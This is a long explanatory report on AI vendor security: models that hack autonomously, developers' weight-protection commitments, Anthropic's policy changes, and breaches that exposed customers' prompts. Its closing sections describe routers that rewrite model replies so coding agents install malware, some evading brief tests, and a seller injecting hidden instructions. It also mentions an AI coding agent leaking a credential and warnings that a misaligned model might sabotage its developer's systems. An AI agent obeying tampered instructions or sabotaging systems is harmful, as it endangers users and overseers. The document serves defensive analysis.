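RAND's scale measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI systems that can hack are changing what attackers can do with a given amount of each. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models took control of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

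Progress has been very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a smaller, weakly defended AISI network. AISI reported that it completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy.

A real company would be harder to break into than the target in AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's success rate on hard tests against real software and hardware was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any test in the top category, "Elite". Even so, AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn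 that rating by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

On RAND's scale, an attacker in the second class works alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. At $168 a run, that budget pays for about 60 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. RAND called for four layers of security at SL4 because states had many zero-days and criminals had few. If a lone criminal can now generate zero-days cheaply, a developer needs some SL4 measures to reach SL3. RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, so the definitions can stay as they are, but its 2024 lists of measures are probably too short.

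The shift is uneven, because a hacking model can't enter a guarded building or intercept a country's telephone traffic, so states keep those advantages. Criminals must also get hold of a capable model without safeguards, which for now probably means waiting for one with open weights. The wait may be short. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and its later tests showed a smaller gap, though it cautions that those tests are little guide to whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

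Developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and they have access to the models before anyone else. But they must still fix the flaws they find, and Nevo warns that defenders adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination. Easier hacking therefore strengthens the case for defences that still work when the software has flaws, such as a physical limit on outgoing data or a network with no outside connection.

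Rapid growth in AI hacking ability makes long construction schedules a problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. Even if the trend only continued, the tasks would be more than 30 times longer by December 2028, around when the first buildings planned under the SL5 standard might open.

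## What developers have publicly committed to

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and how they will protect a model that has them. The frameworks aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a stolen model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they focus on model weights and barely cover customers' files. Customers can still learn from them which attackers a developer expects to keep out. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI makes a firm promise to stop an intelligence service that specifically targets it.

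### Four frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. The table lists it alongside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so a customer should check for a later version before relying on one.

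| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | Attackers it leaves out | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those its existing "ASL-3" protections cover, mainly non-state groups | States that target it specifically; insiders with access to the weights | Anthropic reports the deviation, generally in its next Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Sets its standard by types of control, such as access management, not by attacker | Not specified | No release of a "High" risk model without adequate safeguards; development of a "Critical" one stops until OpenAI has specified a standard for it |
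| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model: RAND's SL2 if it helps with weapons or hacking, SL3 if it speeds up AI research, SL4 if it automates that research | Top-priority state operations | The company decides on a response; the levels are recommendations |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | States | No pause tied to the security standard |

Google DeepMind gives outsiders the most to check, because it ties each dangerous ability to one of RAND's security levels. But it offers these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and argues that one company's security is much less useful if others don't match it. OpenAI commits to the heaviest consequences if its security falls short, but is the least specific about attackers. It also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces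 the change. OpenAI has since rated both of its Astra models "Critical" for hacking, so its customers have good reason to ask which security standard it now applies to those models.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition could excuse Meta from many of the measures that keep a state out, since most of them slow research down.

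### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic logs every change to its policy, which makes its promises about theft the easiest to follow over time. In September 2023 it promised not to train or release a model without stricter safeguards if the model became dangerous enough. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. These levels are separate from RAND's, although the numbers look similar.

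In October 2024 Anthropic clarified which attackers its ASL-3 standard had to stop. It listed activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with familiar techniques. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable means. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to protect models at the level below, ASL-2, against distillation, saying those models were not yet dangerous enough to require it. Sixteen months later, it accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

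On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the list again. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, but now it excluded every "sophisticated insider", whoever they worked for. It defined the term as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Employees who neither had that access nor could request it remained in scope, but they would find it much harder to steal the weights.

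Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 was a response to two risks. One was that many people would get help with biological or chemical weapons, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through jailbreaking the public model than through theft. The other was that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stolen weights. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to either risk.

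This argument is reasonable for catastrophes but much weaker for espionage, because an intelligence service that wants the weights would try to recruit the people Anthropic excluded. The exclusion also means that ASL-3 is not a substitute for RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to end standing access to its model weights. Anthropic (2026) still keeps that description online and calls it non-binding. Under the plans, staff would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. These measures would also hinder a dishonest employee, though Anthropic no longer promised that they would be enough.

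### Whether cloud companies' staff are insiders

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He reasoned that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the data centres that hold them, and that Amazon and Google offer Claude in so many regions that copies must sit in many ordinary data centres. Anthropic had explicitly promised to stop corporate espionage teams, but in his argument a senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order such a team to take a copy.

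With the executive's backing, the team could make small changes to the access logs or divert a new installation of Claude to a machine it chose. Anthropic had described the measures needed to keep a machine's memory secret from someone with physical access, and Habryka noted that most of them were not standard practice in data centres.

Habryka put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would attempt a theft within a year at only around 6 percent. He objected that Anthropic had promised to withstand such an attempt, which he believed it could not do.

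Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later added that the May 2025 amendment addressed Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. As he read the policy, people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights were also insiders. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

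The disagreement then centred on the wording of Anthropic's definition, which covered anyone with access to "systems that process model weights". This could include any technician able to walk up to the server. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking only of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He later clarified that he considered partners' staff without that authorisation to be in scope, and had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them.

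That reading kept the promise from being nearly meaningless, but it brought back Habryka's original question of whether unauthorised staff at a cloud company could get the weights out. Habryka thought they probably could, while Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult. Habryka had inferred the data centres' security from the outside, so he didn't prove a breach. But if a member of Anthropic's own staff needed several attempts to explain whom the commitment covered, a customer reading the policy was unlikely to work it out. The question matters most to customers who buy Claude from a cloud company, because they also rely on that company's staff to keep their own data safe.

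### The February 2026 rewrite

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no list of attackers. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for every frontier developer, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The parts of version 3.4 that concern theft are as follows.

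| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace rare experts in developing new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
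| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and search the logs for threats | Security roughly at SL4; controls that not even the chief executive can get round |

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had reached the threshold in the last row. It based this on the models it expects to build, not those it already has. By Anthropic's own recommendation, a developer in that position probably needs security that can stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, but the company has not committed to having that level of security.

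Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an unusually frank post about what had gone wrong. ASL-3 had proved affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. But the tests for dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call it safe, but the results did not show that it was dangerous either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the evidence was too unclear to do so. Meanwhile, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

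Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone, and cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach. It could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Finally, if Anthropic paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

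Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. The blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about when to release a model. It has promised to make a good argument that a release is safe, but it decides for itself whether the argument is good. Habryka, similarly, didn't much mind how good Anthropic's security was, but he wanted its policy to make meaningful commitments.

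If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it is still committed to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither condition applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which seems to be the situation Anthropic fears.

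Anthropic's argument about competitors is also stronger for pausing research than for protecting weights. A pause that no one else joins may achieve little, but securing a model's weights helps protect them whatever competitors do. As Google DeepMind points out, the world gains less from one company's security if a thief can steal an equally good model elsewhere. The company's customers still benefit, because many of the measures that protect the weights also keep intruders out of the surrounding systems. The better excuse for weaker security is that a developer that accepts SL4's restrictions alone will probably fall behind its competitors.

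### What replaced the commitments

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must describe its precautions and disclose noteworthy changes to them. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it calls "public goals" and not "hard commitments". It grades its own progress on these goals and must say if it falls short. Anthropic's policy also provides for reports of non-compliance to reach the board, and for an outside firm to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its security was effective. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has important redactions, an independent reviewer must see nearly all of the text and publish an opinion.

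The reports have been more useful than some critics expected. Mowshowitz had been sceptical, but after the August 2026 edition admitted to having been wrong, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* found "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming", that the company did not have to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models they were not authorised to use. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data. This may be the incident that the press reported the same month.

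In an update to the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported a working prototype that checks whether Claude's answers come from a particular set of weights. The prototype resembles the check that Rinberg and colleagues tested for catching weights hidden in outgoing text, but Anthropic's aim is to make sure that nobody has tampered with the answers. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. None of this obliges Anthropic to reach a particular level of security by a particular date, but outsiders can see when it misses a goal.

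### The share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if it contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The lawyers who draft such a document want to mention everything that could go wrong, whereas a safety policy is partly meant to advertise how careful the company is.

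About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic describes its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It warns that competitors who copy its models could sell cheaper products without its safety controls. It also admits that its export-control measures have not always worked, that outsiders have got round them, and that it has reported its own violations to the authorities.

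Other warnings bear on theft less directly. Claude now writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code, and Nolan quotes a warning that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", which are the systems that protect the weights. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) singled out the possibility that models will develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The insurance industry as a whole may also be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which matters to customers counting on a vendor to pay for the damage.

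The prospectus is consistent with the safety policy, in which Anthropic also says that it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. The two differ mostly in emphasis. In the policy, the company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, while in the prospectus it explains to investors how it might fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that even the prospectus plays down the danger, but this criticism is mainly about AI escaping human control.

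Neither document gives probabilities, and a company loses little by listing many risks. Still, the prospectus is modest evidence that Anthropic knows of no state theft of its weights, because describing a known theft to investors as only a possibility would be legally risky. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting privacy and security problems as mere risks when it allegedly knew of one that had already occurred. The prospectus is not evidence against a theft that Anthropic has failed to notice.

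### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this voluntary system mandatory. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained very large models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but developers must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

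Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The law requires Anthropic to follow that document, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary.

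SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without triggering this requirement. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed national legislation that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as an incident, even if it caused no death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national version of the California and New York laws, including incident reporting, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

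The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can comply with these binding requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

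Companies that sign the security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. A goal that left out every employee with access to the weights would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The recommended measures include encryption of stored weights, background checks on people with access, limits on the rate of output, and independent security reviews. Signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same ends.

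Under the code, a developer that learns its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, has five days to report it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This applies even if no one was hurt. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, enough to influence a board's decisions.

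Under both reporting systems, developers report to officials but don't have to tell their customers. California exempts the reports from its public records law. A customer could therefore keep sending documents to a company without knowing that it has already reported a serious breach to the EU.

### What a customer can enforce

None of these texts gives an ordinary business customer a right to a particular level of security, or to compensation if the developer falls short. The safety frameworks are the companies' own policies. Anthropic can change its policy without its customers' consent by publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and did so five times between February and July 2026.

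SB 53 lets certain employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting dangers, but gives customers no similar right to sue. Customers can write to the attorney general, who does not have to act. In Europe, a business that builds a model into its own AI system can file a formal complaint with the AI Office. The complaint may lead to an investigation or a fine, but not to compensation for the business. A company that only uses the model for its own office work may not be eligible to file a complaint.

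The prospectus creates the strongest private right to sue, but only for shareholders. A customer who also bought Anthropic shares could sue over a fall in their price if the company had misled investors, but not over the leak of the customer's own contracts. For the leak, the customer would have to rely on its agreement with Anthropic or on laws against misleading customers.

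## How customers are harmed when their AI vendor is a target

The theft of a model's weights doesn't necessarily expose customers' data. Answering prompts doesn't change the weights, so a stolen copy contains nothing that customers have typed into the service since training. A model trained on customers' data is an exception, because it can memorise parts of that data and repeat them later. A hospital with a model trained on its patient records should therefore treat the weights as confidential.

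Attackers harm customers in other ways, depending on what they want.

| What the attacker wants | How it harms the customer |
|---|---|
| The vendor's technology | The attacker comes across the customer's data on the way |
| Something the customer has | The attacker uses the vendor as an entrance |
| Model access to use or sell | The attacker hijacks the customer's account, and the customer pays |
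| Control over what an AI system does | A tampered model or agent acts inside the customer's systems |

### Customer data on the way to the model

The servers that answer customers' requests are an obvious target for an intruder who wants a model's weights, because they hold the weights. They also process customers' prompts in readable form. The intruder might get in through a flaw in the serving software or with a stolen password, collect more credentials to reach other machines, and then start copying the weights. By then, taking the prompts as well requires little extra work.

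Stealing customers' prompts also takes little time. A million prompts of 2,000 tokens each come to about 8 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. If the defender limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, an attacker would need 11.6 days to copy out the model but only 2.2 hours to copy out the prompts. A developer can therefore protect its weights quite well without protecting its customers' data.

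In November 2026 an intruder reached a working server at NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, and then reached other parts of the company's systems. There the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data from 18 AI agents, including their chat histories. On 8 November the intruder could also have seen customers' requests as the server processed them, even those in "confidential mode". NEAR AI calls the intruder an "unauthorized party", which could mean a criminal or a state.

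Customers' data also ends up on systems that aren't used to answer requests. Together AI, another inference provider, had saved samples of customers' prompts in June and July to test its software, and kept them in a private store on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that store in public code. An outsider used it to download the samples. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. Using a published credential doesn't require a state's resources, and searching for working secrets looks more like crime than espionage.

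### From Fireworks to Notion's customers

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including Notion, which makes software that businesses use for documents and notes. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customers' accounts. The second began at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The dates below come from Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

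| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach |
| 23 October | Attackers break into the cloud company |
| 24 October | They reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program of their own |
| 2 November | Notion receives its first notice, disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have accessed customer data |
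| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an account of both breaches |

Notion got its first notice nine days after the attackers reached the development machines, and it took another four days to learn that its customers' data might be involved. Deleting the data at Fireworks could prevent further losses but not recover what the attackers had already copied. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, the second breach exposed some customers' conversations with Notion's AI.

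Those customers had chosen only Notion, but they also depended on the security of Fireworks and the cloud company. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort data for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI. So even customers who avoided open-weight models may have had data at Fireworks.

Fireworks attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group that attacks for money. Greig describes the attackers in the second as cybercriminals, but Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible. According to the same report, the first breach reached some customers' own "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", and the second involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

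### The vendor as an entrance

An attacker targeting a particular customer may find one of its vendors easier to break into. The attacker works out which vendors the customer uses, breaks into one, collects any passwords or keys the customer has shared with it, and logs in to the customer's systems. The customer's security staff see what looks like a normal login.

States have reached customers through other kinds of technology company, including Microsoft in 2023 and, according to the FBI, Twitter.

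Breaking into an AI vendor can help an attacker get into its customers' systems, because customers send vendors so much data. Programmers paste in configuration files with passwords still in them, and coding agents may send such files without anyone deciding to share them. Some companies in the supply chain also hold keys to other companies' systems. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI vendors, can hold a key for every vendor it connects to. Microsoft (2026) adds that it may also hold database connection details. Many businesses run such a program themselves, in which case the weak point is in their own systems.

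Microsoft also describes attacks on Kestra, a program that automates sequences of tasks. The attackers looked for secrets and installed software that mines cryptocurrency, which suggests they were criminals. An intelligence service would be less likely to draw attention to itself that way. It also may not need to log in to the customer's systems. For example, when a security team asks a model to review its code, anyone reading the exchange learns where the flaws are.

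### Two million planted secrets

A vendor that doesn't notice a breach can't warn its customers. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore looked for such breaches by planting secrets in prompts and waiting for someone to use them. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company, and created Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit.

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens to widely used AI services. Canary tokens are planted links or credentials whose use shows that someone has read the text around them. These included web addresses nobody else knew, server passwords, references to private code, and keys to empty AWS accounts, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). Each secret went into only one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems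 that would register its use, so he could tell which prompt had leaked and when he had sent it.

*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Attackers had broken into three inference providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and so obtained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. A rule against storing prompts doesn't prevent theft at that point, and some of the requests stolen in the three breaches carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag.

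The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, listed the files in the AWS accounts and searched for more passwords. The attacker also tried to add new users, who could have kept their access after the owner cancelled the stolen key, and to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's model service. In all, the attacker made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers were on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

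On 1 November the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing whether systems can be hacked, but only to confirm that stolen keys still worked. None of this requires a state, and trying keys in bulk and looking for model access are more typical of criminals, though a state could do the same. The providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

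Other customer data leaked without a break-in. On an online marketplace for AI inference, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in by hand and used the same computer to test several AWS keys. One of those keys had come through a separate routing service that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The service's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

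### The links that MiniMax opened

The study also found that, between July and October, a Chinese AI company visited links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Moore did not name the company at first, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos has since identified it as MiniMax. Prompts sent to American companies that resell MiniMax's models triggered the same visits, so choosing an American host didn't necessarily keep the text away from MiniMax.

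MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, according to the Chinese-language news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). It acknowledged that some of those requests were ZDR requests. It has switched off the monitoring on the routes where it confirmed the problem and deleted the addresses from its log. Apart from the visits to links, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

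This explanation is plausible for many of the visits, since companies do check links for malicious content. It also amounts to an admission that some data from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests was kept. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the visits came 40 to 130 hours after the prompts, so MiniMax's systems, or someone else's, had kept at least the addresses for days.

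A program for downloading code tried to copy private repositories mentioned in prompts, but only when those prompts were sent to MiniMax's models. A security check would not obviously need to copy them. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of setting up a reseller to harvest conversations, so customers have reason to want more than MiniMax's word.

In one incident, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people opened the link on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt, though a stored copy of the link would have been enough. If the prompt was one of those sent to MiniMax, the link could have come from MiniMax's security log.

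The MiniMax leak came from the vendor's own handling of the data, not from an attack by a state or criminals. This difference may matter little to a customer with confidential text.

### OpenRouter's response

Many customers reach these providers through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that on 22 November the company removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models, including some that nobody had flagged, as a precaution. The study found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

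OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually, and is checking whether they pass requests on to others. An endpoint can regain zero-data-retention (ZDR) status only after validation, which suggests that the company previously took at least some providers' promises on trust.

OpenRouter links to security notices from Together AI, Novita and Phala. It removed three providers but had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The removed providers may not be the three that attackers had breached, because OpenRouter was also responding to evidence that providers had broken their own data policies.

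### What planted secrets can show

If a secret has appeared in only one prompt, its use is strong evidence that the prompt leaked somewhere along its route. Keys and passwords give better evidence than links, because people don't log in to a stranger's server by accident, while a security scanner or search tool may open a link automatically. One large American provider kept visiting a planted link for more than two months after a single request to its search service.

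It is harder to tell where a prompt leaked and who took it. Dragos might send a prompt to one company without knowing which others would receive it. The team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. A login from a rented server also gives little evidence of who rented it.

The method can miss a breach too. Suppose an intruder copies 1 percent of a provider's requests and tries one in ten of the keys in them. Each planted key then has a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm, and the chance that at least one of *n* keys does so is

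1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is about 18 percent with 200 keys and over 99 percent with 5,000, which is why the study needed so many prompts. If the intruder reads the prompts but never tries a key, the chance is zero however many keys the researchers plant. An intelligence service that wants a company's negotiating position has no reason to test its AWS keys. The study is therefore much better at detecting thieves who want to use credentials than spies who only want to read the prompts, so the three breaches it found are a minimum.

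Customers can't use the number of breaches to estimate how likely their own vendor is to leak, since Dragos didn't choose its providers as a random sample of the industry. Dragos also sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. But its main findings have support from outside Dragos. Together AI found five decoy credentials planted by security researchers among its leaked samples, and MiniMax has admitted that its systems opened links from ZDR requests.

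### Hijacked accounts

A thief may want only a customer's access to a model. The thief finds an API key or cloud credential, checks that it works, and either uses the model or sells the access. The vendor then bills the customer for the usage.

Some thieves search the internet for AI API keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes somebody who looked for them under the false name "GrokBot". Its experiment used decoy servers with files that seemed to contain cloud credentials, and each credential would raise an alarm if a thief used it in AWS.

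Google's threat analysts and its incident-response company, Mandiant, call the hijacking of model access "LLMJacking". Greig reports that they have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, a business that noticed only when its monthly bill arrived could owe $3 million. The victims include banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

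Smaller customers suffer as well. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, cites a software architect who received a $25,000 bill. An AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key, and another organisation was billed nearly $1 million. Google's figures describe the worst cases its investigators saw, and Okta's are three examples, so neither source shows the typical loss.

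Google attributes the hijackings it has studied to various groups seeking money, some of which break in and pass the access to others to sell. These groups are criminals, but their buyers may include companies that copy American models through bought accounts, because some of the resellers that supply those companies use stolen keys. If a business's stolen key reached such a reseller, the vendor could mistake the business for one copying its model and close its account.

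People who buy the stolen access also take a risk. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers keep their prices low partly by secretly substituting other models and by selling buyers' prompts and the models' answers as training data. An employee who uses a cheap reseller for Claude may therefore be giving company documents to someone who intends to sell them.

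### Tampered models and agents

An AI agent can run commands and use other software, so whoever controls its instructions can act with its permissions. An attacker can do this by changing the model's replies on their way back to the agent, without altering the model's weights.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature. The agent sends the task to a model through a router, and the model replies with a command to install a piece of software. A malicious router replaces the software's name with the name of malware. The reply looks normal, so the agent installs the malware on the programmer's machine. Encryption between the agent and the router doesn't prevent this, because the router has to decrypt the message to pass it on.

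Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 428 such routers, according to Live Bitcoin News. One of the 28 paid routers and 8 of the 400 free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Two routers attacked only under particular conditions, which would help them pass a brief test. The researchers bought the paid routers from online shops and got the free ones from public developer communities, so the overall rate of about 2 percent is weak evidence about established vendors. Operators who cheat random customers are most likely criminals.

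Dragos found a less obvious kind of interference. One seller added about 1,000 tokens of instructions to every prompt. Whatever the instructions were for, the customer could not see them or tell how they changed the answers.

A state that had broken into a vendor could alter the AI's replies to only one customer, so other customers would have nothing to report.

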